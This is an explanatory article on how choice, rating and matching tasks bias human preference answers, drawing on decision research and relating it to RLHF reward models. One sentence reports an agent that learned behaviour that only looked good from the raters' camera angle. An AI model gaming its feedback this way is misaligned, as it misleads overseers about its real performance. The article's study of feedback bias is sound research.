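# Biases in human preference elicitation and how to reduce them in feedback data

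## What people are asked, and what counts as a bias

Preference elicitation means finding out what people value by asking them. Market researchers use it to learn which product features matter to buyers, and economists use it to put a money value on things that have no market price, such as clean air. AI developers now also use it on a large scale, asking people which of two outputs is better and training the system on the answers.

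People's answers depend on the form of the question. The same person may choose one option over another, then put a higher price on the one they rejected. When such discrepancies run in the same direction across many people, researchers call this a bias, and anyone who relies on the answers inherits it.

### Three questions about two ski trips

Suppose a travel company wants to know how a customer values ski trips. Trip A costs $600 and has slopes graded 90 for quality and a 70% chance of excellent snow. Trip B costs $300 and has slopes graded 70 and a 90% chance of excellent snow. The company can ask in three ways. In a choice task, the customer picks the best option from a set of two or more, here A or B. In a rating task, the customer scores one trip at a time on a fixed scale, say from 1 (worst) to 9 (best). In a matching task, the company leaves the price of A blank and the customer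 fills in the price that would make A exactly as good as B.

Price, slope quality and chance of snow are attributes, the features on which the options differ. The values an attribute can take, such as $300 or $600, are its levels. The value that one level adds to an option is a part-worth. In the simplest account of how people value things, the part-worths just add up:

V(x) = Σ vᵢ(xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the level of attribute i in option x, and vᵢ(xᵢ) is the part-worth of that level. The part-worths below are based on a hypothetical customer in *Expressing Preferences in a Principal-Agent Task* (Huber, Ariely and Fischer, 2002), scaled so that the worst possible trip is worth 0 points and the best 100.

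| Attribute | Worst level | Middle level | Best level | Attribute weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $900: 0 | $600: 36 | $300: 45 | 45% |
| Slope quality | 70: 0 | 80: 17.5 | 90: 35 | 35% |
| Chance of excellent snow | 50%: 0 | 70%: 4 | 90%: 20 | 20% |

The attribute weight in the last column is the range of an attribute's part-worths as a share of the summed ranges of all attributes. It depends on which levels are on offer. If no trip cost more than $600, the range for price would shrink from 45 points to 9 and its weight to 14%, though the customer's feelings about money would not have changed. The steps within an attribute can also be uneven. This customer gains 36 points when the price falls from $900 to $600 but only 9 when it falls another $300, so the low-end weight for price, the share of its value range that lies between the worst level and the middle one, is 80%.

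Trip A is worth 36 + 35 + 4 = 75 points and trip B is worth 45 + 0 + 20 = 65, so in the choice task the customer should pick A. In the rating task, if 0 points is a score of 1 and 100 points is a score of 9, A scores 7.0 and B scores 6.2, which round to 7 and 6. In the matching task, A has to lose 10 points to equal B, so its price must be worth 26 points instead of the 36 that $600 is worth. If value changes evenly between $900 and $600, that price is about $683. A actually costs less than that, so it is again the better trip.

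All three answers rank the trips in the same order, but they carry different amounts of information. The choice shows only which trip is better, while the match gives the difference as $83. Ratings are coarse, so on a scale from 1 to 5 both trips would round to 4. This tie would lose information without favouring either trip.

Procedure invariance is the requirement that the order of preference stay the same however people are asked. Its companion, description invariance, is the requirement that equivalent wordings of the same options get the same answer. Slovic, one of the psychologists who discovered how often procedure invariance fails, explains it by comparison with weighing in his 1995 review, *The Construction of Preference*. To find the heavier of two objects, one can put them on the two sides of a pan balance, which resembles choice, or put each in turn on a sliding scale, which resembles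 matching. Both methods identify the same object as heavier. But if the customer picks A in the choice task and then writes $550 in the matching task, the two answers disagree, because a trip that only equals B at $550 is worse than B at $600.

Additivity is an assumption that people can violate without making a mistake. Someone who values good slopes only when there is snow has sensible preferences, but no sum of separate part-worths can represent them. Procedure invariance is less demanding, requiring only that a person's ranking of the options, however they arrive at it, stay the same when the question changes.

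### How a system learns from the answers

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary request, so developers try to infer one from comparisons. Raters, the people who supply the feedback, look at two outputs of a language model, or two short clips of a robot's behaviour, and say which is better. In the textbook chapter *Preference Data*, Lambert also describes scores from 1 to 5 for single answers, and comparison scales with five or eight steps that let raters record how strongly they prefer A to B. Developers commonly train on the relative order, and even those who collected eight-step answers reduced them to A or B before training. Lambert does not list matching among the interfaces.

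The values by which outcomes are scored form a reward function; for the ski trips, V is one. A reward model is the approximation of it that a developer fits to the raters' answers. The fitting needs a preference model, an assumption about how reward produces stated preferences, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[r(A) − r(B)]))

In this formula, r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two options, and β, the rationality parameter, measures how reliably people pick the option with the higher reward. Lambert derives the version with β = 1 in *Lecture 2*, part of a course that accompanies the textbook. He assigns each option a positive strength and sets its chance of winning to its own strength divided by the sum of the two. Writing each strength as the exponential of a score and dividing through gives the formula. Only the difference between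 the scores matters, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the options' chances of winning. Lambert calls the model "a useful approximation, not a law of nature."

In the ski trip example, A has a reward of 7.5 and B has 6.5, measured in tens of points. The probability that a rater picks A is 73% when β = 1, 95% when β = 3, and 50% when β = 0. Fitting reverses this calculation: if 73 out of 100 raters pick A, the logarithm of 73/27 is nearly 1, which recovers the ten-point difference. A real reward model is a neural network that scores new outputs, and training adjusts it to make the choices in the data as probable as possible.

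The data alone don't determine β, because a 73% share fits a reward difference of 1 with β = 1 just as well as a difference of 2 with β = 0.5. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that estimating β requires a calibration task with a known true reward, which is unavailable for most tasks. The usual practice is to set β to 1.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, then trains the system against the reward model. The system produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the system to raise the scores. For language models, developers subtract a penalty when the system drifts too far from its starting version. In the generic scheme Kaufmann and colleagues describe, this phase alternates with further rounds of feedback on the system's newer behaviour. Between those rounds, the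 reward model replaces the raters, so the system learns whatever the reward model picked up from their answers, including mistakes.

### Errors that average out and errors that do not

The Bradley–Terry model allows for one kind of mistake, random error that favours neither option. As Kaufmann and colleagues explain, one can derive the model by supposing that a rater perceives each option's value plus a random disturbance, and picks the option with the higher total. If the disturbances have a Gumbel distribution, which is a bell-like curve, the formula follows exactly, and a high β means that the disturbances are small compared with the differences in value. Some developers make a second allowance for random error by assuming that raters answer completely at random one time in ten.

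Random error mostly increases the amount of data needed. In an experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), noise drawn from a Bradley–Terry model changed 33.6% of 300,000 preference labels. The scaling trend under study still held, with a slightly looser fit. The paper's explanation is that noisy labels require more samples before the noise averages out.

Collecting more data does not correct a systematic bias. If something about the question leads every rater to count the better slopes of trip A for 20 points when they are worth 35, A drops to 60 points while B stays at 65, and the share of raters who pick A falls from 73% to about 38%. The standard error of that share is about 5 percentage points with 100 comparisons and half a point with 10,000, so the larger sample can make the developer practically certain of the false conclusion that people prefer B.

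*Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) used a simulation to compare the effects of random and systematic rating errors. A system learned to predict simulated human ratings by combining the scores of several automated judges, while the experimenters corrupted a growing share of the ratings it learned from. Random errors of up to 3 points did less harm than a consistent shift of up to 2 points. Compressing the ratings into a narrower band of the scale did the most harm. When half of the data was corrupted, the systematic distortions reduced the share of variation that the system could explain to below 40%. Because the raters were simulated, these results are evidence of what such errors do once they are in the data, but not of how common they are.

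Feedback data can be biased even when raters don't influence one another and come from different places. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) considers raters whose judgement shifts under stressful working conditions. Shifts that are independent and centred on a stable preference add noise that averages out as labels accumulate, but shifts that mostly go one way remain after averaging, even if every rater works alone. Checking whether raters agree doesn't guard against this, because raters who share a bias agree with one another. The paper proposes a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, and leaves open whether stress shifts judgement in this way.

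### Why a bias is hard to prove

In the ski example, the bias was easy to spot because the table fixed the true part-worths in advance. No such table exists for a real customer. If someone cares far more about avoiding a bad slope than about getting an excellent one, that may be a distortion, or bad slopes may really spoil this person's holiday more than excellent ones improve it. Huber and colleagues point out that in many settings an observer cannot tell whether loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, is an error or a fact about how losses feel.

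An observer can detect inconsistency between a person's answers. Slovic reports an experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino in which people first chose between two bets and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each, a matching task with cash as the answer. The safer bet offered an 11 in 12 chance to win 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance to lose 24. The long shot offered a 2 in 12 chance to win 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance to lose 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But the long shot got the higher selling price about 88% of the time, and 87% of the time among those who had chosen the safer bet. These figures imply that only about one in nine of those who chose the long shot priced the safer bet higher, whereas carelessness would have produced reversals in both directions.

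In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit this result with better incentives, an option to declare indifference and economists in charge of the sessions, but the reversals persisted. Two later teams eliminated them in market settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Another possible explanation was that people's preferences are circular, so that someone might prefer the safe bet to the long shot, the long shot to a sum of cash, and the cash to the safe bet. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman tested this in 1990 by adding a cash amount between a person's two stated prices and asking for choices between the cash and each bet. They found that only 10% of the reversals were circular and the other 90% were failures of procedure invariance.

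A preference reversal shows only that the two answers cannot both be right. Researchers say that people "overprice" a long shot when they ask more for it than the sum they would choose over it. Slovic warns against taking this label to mean that the choice is the true preference and the price is the error.

There may be no true preference to measure. Slovic's review compares three views of people's values. In the first, values exist in the way that body temperature does, and people report them with some error. In the second, people know their values directly, as they know the multiplication table. In the third, people form their values only when asked. Slovic thinks the evidence fits the third best. When a decision is complex or unfamiliar, people construct a preference while they answer, for example by starting from a convenient number and adjusting it, or by relying on whichever attribute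 seems most important. A different question leads them to construct it differently, so it is unclear what an answer would have to match to be unbiased.

How far this applies to raters depends on what they are judging. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) accept that disagreement is mostly random error when raters understand the criterion in the same way, hold stable views and answer through an interface that does not distort them. These conditions probably hold for many comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse answer. They often do not hold for judgements about political neutrality or emotional support, where some raters will give an answer without having any opinion. A constructed preference can still be worth learning from. A rater who picks A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference for it, provided that the other 25%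 reflect considerations somebody would defend. If the rater's choice changes with the order in which the answers are shown, we can call that a bias without knowing what the rater truly wants, because nobody thinks the order should matter.

An agent task can show which answers are wrong, and by how much, because people judge on behalf of someone else using values the experimenter has given them, so the correct answers are known. Huber and colleagues, who used ski trips for this, divide a value judgement into three stages: taking in the information, understanding the appropriate trade-offs, and expressing those trade-offs in the form the task requires. A customer can misread the snow forecast, read it correctly but not know what 20 percentage points of snow are worth in dollars, or know both and still be unsure whether a 75-point trip deserves a 7 or an 8.

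Feedback for learning systems can go wrong at each stage too. Kaufmann and colleagues mention an agent that learned a behaviour that looked good only from the raters' camera angle. Changing the answer scale would not have helped, because the raters lacked the information they needed. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, so they differ over what they are supposed to be trading off. An agent task that displays the values removes most of the difficulty from the first two stages, but not from the last. Huber and colleagues therefore treat performance in it as an upper bound on how well people can express values through a given task.

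## Why choice and matching give different weights to the same attributes

If someone fills in a number to make two options equally good, they should be equally likely to choose either one later. Slovic tested this in 1975 by asking people to compare baseball players. One player had a batting average (the share of turns at bat that end in a hit) of .273 and 26 home runs. The other had an average of .287 and a blank for home runs, which participants filled in so that both players would be worth the same to a team. When the same people later chose between players they had made equal, they picked the one with the better batting average more often than chance would predict. This is an example of the prominence effect, in which the more important attribute, here batting average, counts for more in choice than in matching. Erlandsson, Lindkvist and colleagues (2020), in *Moral preferences in helping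 dilemmas expressed by matching and forced choice*, trace research on the effect back to this experiment.

### Lives against money

Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic gave the standard demonstration in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988). Participants read that traffic accidents kill about 600 people a year in Israel and that the transport ministry is considering two programmes. Programme X would reduce deaths to 500 a year and cost $55 million, while Programme Y would reduce them to 570 and cost $12 million. One group chose between the programmes. Another group saw the same figures without the cost of X, and filled in the cost that would make the two equally good. Anyone who wrote less than $55 million thought X was not worth its actual cost, and so preferred Y.

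About two thirds of the first group chose X, but only about 4% of the second group gave answers that favoured it. X saves 70 more lives than Y for an extra $43 million, which is about $614,000 per life. Most people who chose acted as if a life were worth more than that, while nearly everyone who matched acted as if it were worth less. For example, someone who wrote $30 million valued the 70 lives at $18 million, or about $257,000 each.

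The 1988 paper explains this by letting the weights depend on the task. In a simple version, the value of a programme is

V = w · (lives saved) − cost

and w is higher when people choose than when they match. The proposed reason is that a choice needs only a winner, and "X saves more lives" is a good enough argument to pick one. A matching task needs a number, so people have to work out how much money a life should cost.

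If this is right, the effect should appear in other tasks that invite a qualitative answer. In *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, Fischer and Hawkins (1993) tested several tasks on pairs of options that differed on two attributes, such as price and quality. People favoured the option that was better on the more important attribute most often when they chose between the options or judged how strongly they preferred one to the other. They did so least often when they matched options or stated values in money, and ratings came out in between. Some AI developers let raters say how much better one answer is than another. These strength-of-preference judgments probably give the most important attribute the same extra weight as plain choices do.

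Erlandsson and colleagues looked for the effect in decisions about whom to help. They asked 1,007 people at two Swedish university campuses to match medical projects, for example by stating how many adults a project would have to treat to be as attractive as one that treats 100 children. At least a month later, 150 of them chose between projects they had matched as equally attractive, and were advised to flip a coin if they had no preference. In the matching task, 74 of these people had valued a child's life above an adult's. When they had to choose, 73% of the 74 picked the project that saved children over the one that saved a larger number of adults. Careless matching can't easily explain this, because someone who had mistakenly written too high a number of adults would later find the adult project more attractive and choose it.

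The study's most striking figures are weaker evidence. In the matching task, 88% of participants valued women and men equally, yet when 135 of these people had to choose, 84% picked the project that treated women. A preference too slight to make participants give an answer other than the round number 100 could still decide a choice between two otherwise identical projects. The women's project also appeared first on the page, and 61% of people picked the first project when the two were identical. When Erlandsson and colleagues varied the order in a second study, more than 80% still chose to help women. One of their eight attributes, whether a project rescues people from certain death, gave inconsistent results across the two studies.

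Professional experience does not seem to remove the effect. In *The prominence effect in health-care priority setting*, Persson and colleagues (2022) asked 1,348 Swedish residents and international experts on health-care priorities to compare treatments that differed in health risk and cost. Participants first matched the treatments so that they found them equally attractive. When they then had to choose, the public chose the option that was better for health 92% of the time, and the experts did so 84% of the time.

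### Answering in dollars

The matching group in the road-safety problem answered in dollars, and this alone may have increased the weight of cost. Scale compatibility is the tendency for an attribute to gain weight when the answer is given in its own units. Here, both scale compatibility and prominence would give cost more weight in matching than in choice, because cost was both the attribute people filled in and the less important one. If people had filled in the number of deaths instead, the two effects would have worked in opposite directions. The study by Erlandsson and colleagues has a similar problem, because participants always filled in a number of patients or a survival rate and never an age or a sex.

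The usual explanation is anchoring. People start from a number in front of them, adjust it for everything else, and stop too early. In the ski example, trip B costs $300, and trip A would be equally good at $683. A customer who starts from $300 and adjusts only three quarters of the way to $683 answers about $588. Trip A actually costs $600, so this answer implies that B is the better trip, although A is worth 10 points more. A's better slopes, less its poorer snow, are worth $383 to the customer, but the answer allows only $288 for them. An analyst who treated the answer as accurate would therefore conclude that each dollar matters a third more than it does.

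The distortion can be far larger than that. Borcherding, Eppel and von Winterfeldt (1991), in *Comparison of Weighting Judgments in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, had 200 people weight the attributes of possible sites for a nuclear waste repository in the United States. They used four methods:

- **Ratio:** people say how many times more important one attribute is than another.
- **Swing weighting:** people compare the value of moving each attribute from its worst level to its best.
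- **Trade-off:** people match pairs of options.
- **Pricing out:** people put a dollar figure on each improvement.

Huber and colleagues report that pricing out made price ten times as important as the other methods did. In the other methods, the attribute used for the answer rotated, so no single attribute gained weight from being used that way every time.

Borcherding and colleagues also compared the weights with those of managers at the Department of Energy. Pricing out agreed with the managers best, which is evidence against treating it as the faulty method. The managers' weights are not ground truth, though, and people who handle budgets may think in dollars whatever the question. The ratio and swing methods agreed fairly well with each other but poorly with the managers, so agreement between methods did not guarantee agreement with the people responsible for the decision. Borcherding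 and colleagues recommended using pricing out together with a more careful version of the trade-off method.

### Bets that change places

The preference reversals in the Las Vegas casino repeated a laboratory result from Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*. Across three experiments, 261 male undergraduates chose between a safer bet and a long shot, then later bid for each one separately. The experimenters varied whether people stated buying or selling prices, and whether they played the bets for real or received an hourly wage.

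In an interview from this research, one student repeatedly chose one bet but bid more for the other. Bet A gave him 11 chances in 36 to win 1,600 points and otherwise lost him 150. Bet B gave him 35 chances in 36 to win 400 points and otherwise lost him 100. Their average values are almost the same, about 385 and 386 points. According to Lichtenstein and Slovic, he chose B all three times, bid 400 for it all three times, and bid 500, 650 and 550 for A. If he had been willing to trade on these answers, he could have bought A for 550 points, exchanged it for B and sold B for 400, losing 150 points.

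The explanation combines anchoring with scale compatibility. A person who bids starts with the amount to win and adjusts it downward for the chance of losing, so the prize dominates the bid. A person choosing between bets has no such starting point. Lichtenstein and Slovic thought the finding was inconsistent with every model of risky decisions, but added that "one need not call this behavior irrational."

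Grether and Plott found in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) that reversals became more common when the bets were for real money, which suggests that they aren't just careless answers to hypothetical questions. However, later theorists have disputed the measure behind that comparison. Practice in a market can eliminate reversals, but it takes time. In *The preference reversal phenomenon* (1996), Cox and Grether still observed them in the first round of an auction. People who give feedback on AI outputs seldom get anything like the repeated losses that teach a bidder to be consistent.

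### Do the weights really change?

A change in how people combine attributes, rather than in the weights they give them, could also explain these results. In three experiments, Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) asked people to judge bets either by rating their attractiveness or by stating a buying price. The order of preference changed with the task in ways that contingent weighting did not fit. The researchers concluded that the task changes the rule people use to combine chances and prizes. Someone might add separate values for the chance and the prize when rating a bet, but multiply the prize by the chance of winning when pricing it. If so, no adjustment of attribute weights will convert one kind of answer exactly into the other.

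A more radical possibility is that people have stable preferences but report them with error. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which each person has a true value y* for a lottery, the sure sum they find exactly as good. When they state a value, they report y* plus a random error. When they choose between the lottery and a sure sum y, they take the sum if it exceeds y* plus another random error. Both errors average zero, but they can differ in size.

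Suppose that y* is $22, the sure sum is $20, and errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of $2 in stated values and $8 in choice. This person values the lottery below $20 about 16% of the time but chooses the $20 about 40% of the time. They look more cautious when they choose, even though their preference is the same, because larger errors move the share of choices closer to 50%.

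The casino results could have arisen this way. If all the gamblers slightly preferred the long shot, but priced it fairly consistently and chose almost at random, they would split about evenly in the choice task and still nearly always give the long shot the higher price. Their reversals would also go mostly in one direction, which would not happen if their choices and prices were equally random.

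The same explanation does not work for the road-safety programmes, where the gap between the two tasks was more than 60 percentage points. If errors are symmetric, each person's probability of favouring an option must be on the same side of 50% in both tasks. The two probabilities therefore differ by at most 50 points, and so do the averages over any group of people. Either people valued lives differently in the two tasks, or at least one of the tasks pushed their answers in a particular direction.

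O'Donoghue and colleagues applied tests of this kind to 323 earlier experiments on risk. Choices looked more cautious than stated values in most of them, in line with the textbook account. But even under the strictest assumptions about error, only 20% differed from what stable preferences allow by more than chance would explain. This test is weak because a wide range of results would pass it. The team also had more detailed data from 424 experiments in which the same people both chose and stated values. By further assuming that preferences and errors follow normal distributions, they rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of experiments. Choices were more cautious in about half of the groups and stated values in the rest, depending on the kind of lottery. So the task does seem to affect measured risk preferences, but no single correction would remove the effect, and some of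 the rejections may reflect a wrong assumption about error.

### Valuations that drift towards the middle

Imprecise thinking can also push answers in one direction. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, propose that two options are hard to compare when each has large advantages over the other. This difficulty makes people's choices less consistent without favouring either option. But when people price something that is hard to compare with money, their answers drift towards the middle of the range of possible prices.

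A 19% chance of $23.50 and a 94% chance of $4.75 are both worth about $4.47 on average, so anyone who dislikes risk should take the second. The safer bet is easier to compare with cash because it is nearly certain. The riskier bet's price could be anywhere from nothing to $23.50, so people who are unsure shift their answer up towards the middle of that range, near $12. For the safer bet, the shift is small and, if anything, downward. People therefore put a higher price on the riskier bet even though they would choose the safer one.

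If this account is right, the reversal should disappear when people answer in a unit that suits the riskier bet better. Shubatt and Yang tested this with 151 people. Some valued each bet in money, and others stated what chance of winning $24 would be as good as the bet. People mostly chose the safer bets, but those who answered in money gave the riskier bets higher values on average. Those who answered in chances gave the safer bets higher values, in line with the choices. In a parallel experiment with 152 people on delayed payments, such as $27 in 750 days against $8.25 in 30 days, the reversal likewise disappeared when people answered with a delay instead of a sum.

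Scale compatibility also predicts this switch, because answering in chances should give the chance of winning more weight. People's uncertainty about their answers is better evidence for imprecision. On average, it was 56% higher for the riskier bets than for the safer ones when they answered in money, but 16% lower when they answered in chances. Among people who answered in money, those with above-median uncertainty reversed their preferences about 16 percentage points more often, for both bets and delays, though the difference for bets fell just short of statistical significance. Both mechanisms may contribute. Shubatt and Yang's list of fourteen regularities that their model covers does not include the prominence effect.

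The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the reliability of a choice depends only on the difference in reward between the options. In one experiment, participants picked phone plans for a consumer whose data use they knew, so each question had a correct answer. When shown the same pair again, they switched about 5% of the time if one plan was better on almost every count, and more than four times as often if the plans involved the sharpest trade-offs. Trade-offs made choices less consistent even between pairs with the same difference in value, so a model with a single rationality parameter for all comparisons would miss the effect.

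### Which answer is the mistake?

Some experimental economists regard choice as the gold standard and treat any departure from it as an error of valuation. Choices resemble real decisions and contain no number to anchor on. But if the prominence account is right, people who have a good reason for picking an option can overlook how much they give up for it. Someone who always picks the safer treatment will spend more on small health gains than they said those gains were worth. Persson and colleagues suggest that this is why people making health-care decisions neglect what else the money could have bought. Matching forces people to face the trade-off, but it leaves them open to anchoring and gives extra weight to the attribute they fill in. Having them match on each attribute in turn may partly cancel out that extra weight.

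When people's true values are unknown, we can't tell whether choice or matching weights the attributes correctly. A reward model fitted to comparisons will learn the weights people use in choice, whether or not they would endorse the trade-offs those weights imply. In Huber and colleagues' agent task, matching still gave too much weight to the attribute in which people gave their answer.

An experiment can sometimes identify the mistake without assuming what people's values are, if one attribute matters only because of another. In *Preferences for Proxy Attributes*, Fischer, Damodaran and colleagues (1987) asked people to evaluate pollution controls by trading off cost first against the amount of illness that pollution causes, and then against the level of emissions, a proxy (indirect measure) for illness. If someone cares about emissions only because they make people ill, the value they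 put on an emissions cut should follow from the value they put on preventing illness and the amount of illness the cut is likely to prevent.

Suppose a person would spend $10 million to prevent 1,000 illnesses, and the proposed emissions cut would prevent 200 on average. If every illness counts equally, the cut is worth $2 million to them. Nearly all the participants gave emissions, the proxy for illness, more weight than this kind of calculation justifies. In a simulated policy decision, the excess weight led to substantially worse outcomes by the participants' own standards.

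Fischer and colleagues compared three explanations. People might assume that emissions cause the most likely amount of illness, ignoring the uncertainty, or they might assume the worst case. In the third explanation, which fitted best, people never translate emissions into illness. They consult a general attitude, such as "health matters about as much as money", and apply it to whichever attribute stands for health. This attitude doesn't depend on how much illness is at stake, so the person in the example might spend close to $10 million on the emissions cut, and would be willing to spend as much if it prevented only 20 illnesses.

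## How reference points and the other options shown shift choices and ratings

Prominence and scale compatibility change how much one attribute counts relative to another, but distortions can also arise within a single attribute. In the ski example, the customer gains 17.5 points when slope quality rises from 70 to 80 and another 17.5 when it rises from 80 to 90. Someone who answers as if the first step mattered more shows negativity, the tendency to give too much weight to differences at the bad end of an attribute.

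Negativity can reverse a preference. Trip B ($300, slopes graded 70, a 90% chance of excellent snow) is worth 65 points. Trip C, with the middle level of each attribute ($600, 80 and 70%), is worth 57.5. To illustrate this, Huber and colleagues raise the low-end weight from 80% to 90% for price, from 50% to 70% for slope quality and from 20% to 50% for snow. The best and worst levels keep their values, so B stays at 65, but C rises to 75 and the customer picks it, although it is really the worse trip.

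### Losses and early eliminations

One possible cause is reference dependence. People judge a level as a gain or a loss from some reference point, and loss aversion gives the losses more weight. Suppose that the reference point is the middle level and that losses count λ times as much as gains. An attribute with a true low-end weight of w then gets a low-end weight of

λw / (λw + 1 − w)

If λ is 2, the low-end weight rises from 50% to 67% for slope quality, from 80% to 89% for price and from 20% to 33% for snow. The weight rises only if the reference point lies inside the range. If customers took the best level as their reference, every step would be a loss, and the low-end weight would not change.

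Screening is another possible cause. People who face several options may drop any with an unacceptable level of some attribute before they compare the rest. A customer who rules out slopes graded 70 eliminates trip B without noticing that it is cheap and has the best snow, so those advantages can't make up for its slopes. People could also keep only options with the best level of an attribute, but Huber and colleagues knew of just one study that had found this.

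Screening and loss aversion should both affect choices. People choosing among several options need to pick only one, so screening saves them effort. In a rating task, they can't screen out options because every option needs a score. Loss aversion still applies, though, because they see one option at a time and the middle of the range they have seen so far becomes a natural reference point.

In matching, each option serves as the reference for the other, and people focus more on the difference between the two levels than on where the levels lie. This focus should protect them from negativity, though it could lead them to treat equal steps as equally valuable when they are not. For this customer, 20 percentage points of snow are worth 4 points at the bottom of the range and 16 at the top. Huber and colleagues did find the most negativity in choice, less in rating and almost none in matching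 in their agent task.

In 1987, Klein and Bither proposed a rival account, the utility-dependent cutoff, in which people simplify a choice by ignoring small differences in value, whether at the good or the bad end of an attribute. The ski customer would ignore the 9-point difference in value between $600 and $300, and the 4-point difference between a 50% and a 70% chance of snow. This is a sensible way to save effort, because ignoring small differences loses the least value.

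Cutoffs and negativity make the same prediction for price, since ignoring the step from $600 to $300 leaves all the weight at the low end. For snow, cutoffs would push the low-end weight from 20% towards zero, while negativity would raise it. According to Huber and colleagues, Klein and Bither's evidence fitted cutoffs but could not distinguish them from negativity. A proper test needs attributes like snow, where the larger gain comes at the good end.

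### Judging options together and one at a time

People can only penalise a bad level of an attribute if they recognise it as bad. The psychologist Christopher Hsee used the term evaluability for how easily someone can judge a level without a comparison. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (1996), he asked people what they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and was like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover.

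People who saw both dictionaries offered an average of $27 for the larger one, which had a torn cover, and $19 for the smaller one. People who saw only one offered less for the larger ($20) than for the smaller ($24). A torn cover is easy to recognize as a defect, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary until they can compare it with another.

Everyone in this experiment answered in dollars, so the form of the answer cannot explain the reversal. In practice, people usually choose between options they see side by side and rate options they see alone, so a difference between choices and ratings may come from the comparison rather than the scale. Someone who scores one chatbot answer at a time would probably notice a clumsy sentence, but might not realise that the answer leaves out something important until they see another answer that includes it.

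### How a third option changes the preference between two others

*Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (Huber, Payne and Puto, 1982) introduced what is now called the attraction effect. The researchers added a decoy to a pair of options. One option dominated the decoy, meaning that the decoy was worse on at least one attribute and better on none, but the other option did not. The option that dominated the decoy became more popular.

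*Choice Based on Reasons* (Simonson, 1989) replicated the effect with 372 students. In one problem, they chose between two cars, one with a ride quality of 83 that did 24 miles per gallon and one with a ride quality of 73 that did 33 miles per gallon. Some also saw a decoy.

| Cars on offer | Smoother car (83, 24 mpg) | Economical car (73, 33 mpg) |
|---|---|---|
| These two only | 39% | 61% |
| With a decoy at 80 and 24 mpg | 62% | 33% |
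| With a decoy at 70 and 33 mpg | 23% | 76% |

Hardly anyone chose the decoys, but adding them changed which of the other cars most students preferred. Simonson argues that people who are unsure of their preference pick the option they can best justify. A decoy makes one car easier to justify because anyone can see that the car is better than its decoy, even if people disagree about whether a smooth ride matters more than fuel economy. The effect was stronger among students who expected the class to evaluate their choices, which supports this explanation.

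The same reasoning led Simonson to predict a compromise effect, in which an option gains when it becomes the middle one in the set. A calculator with 16 functions and a 3% risk of needing repair received 26% of choices when it was at one end of the range and 48% when it was in the middle. Across eleven products in five categories, being in the middle added 17.5 percentage points on average, and the gain was statistically significant for nine products. Expecting to justify the choice made little difference this time, so the evidence for Simonson's explanation is weaker here. Negativity could also contribute, because each option at the ends of the range is the worst on some attribute, while the middle one is not.

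An option that nobody can choose can still shift choices between the others. Simonson offered students an apartment 11 miles away in very good condition (rated 90) and one 6 miles away in fair condition (rated 75). Half chose the 6-mile apartment. When the students also read about an unavailable apartment 1 mile away in worse condition (rated 60), that share rose to 66%.

### Why these effects contradict the Bradley–Terry model

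The Bradley–Terry formula covers two options. Its standard extension to a larger set S is

P(A from S) = exp(β r(A)) / Σ exp(β r(x)), summed over every option x in S

Dividing the probability of A by that of B cancels the sum in their denominators and leaves exp(β[r(A) − r(B)]), which doesn't depend on the other options. The relative odds of A and B should therefore be the same in every set that includes both. *An Illustrated Guide to Context Effects* lists this constant ratio rule among the properties that researchers test using context effects.

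In Simonson's data, the odds of choosing the smoother car over the economical one were about 0.64 to 1 without a decoy, 1.9 to 1 with the decoy that favoured it and 0.3 to 1 with the other decoy. With β set to 1, the logarithms of these odds give reward differences of −0.45, 0.63 and −1.20. A developer who fitted a reward model to choices from just one of these sets could conclude that either car was better, depending on the set. Allowing β to vary between the sets would not remove the conflict, because β changes the size of the predicted preference but not its direction.

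Differences between people can't explain the result either. If some people care only about comfort and others only about fuel, a new option may take customers mainly from the one it resembles. This changes the group's odds even though each person follows the formula. But a new option can only take customers away from existing ones, so no existing option's share should rise. Choice theorists call this requirement regularity, and the smoother car's rise from 39% to 62% violates it.

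Showing raters only two outputs at a time may not avoid the problem, since the students who read about the unavailable apartment also had just two options to choose from. An output that a rater remembers from an earlier comparison could conceivably have a similar influence, and the formula has no term for it.

### Do the effects survive with realistic products?

In most demonstrations of the attraction effect, people read a small table of numbers. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) ran 19 studies in which people could taste, see or otherwise judge at least one attribute without a number, and found no attraction effect in any of them. In one study, people sampled cherry and grape Kool-Aid, and some also tried a watered-down grape version. Under the attraction effect, the weak grape drink should have made normal grape more popular, but normal grape's share fell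 from 53% to 39%, a drop just short of statistical significance.

Frederick and colleagues then kept the options the same and changed only how they displayed the probabilities. They offered 791 people a choice between a 73% chance of $12 and a 28% chance of $33, with or without a decoy that offered a 28% chance of $30. When the probabilities appeared as numbers, the decoy raised the share choosing the $33 bet from 21% to 37%. When they appeared as the shaded part of a wheel, the share was 34% without the decoy and 35% with it.

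A similar experiment with televisions found an attraction effect when picture quality was shown as a numerical rating, but not when it was shown with a sample image. With the image, the decoy seemed to make people less likely to choose the television it resembled, but this did not replicate in a follow-up with about 4,000 people.

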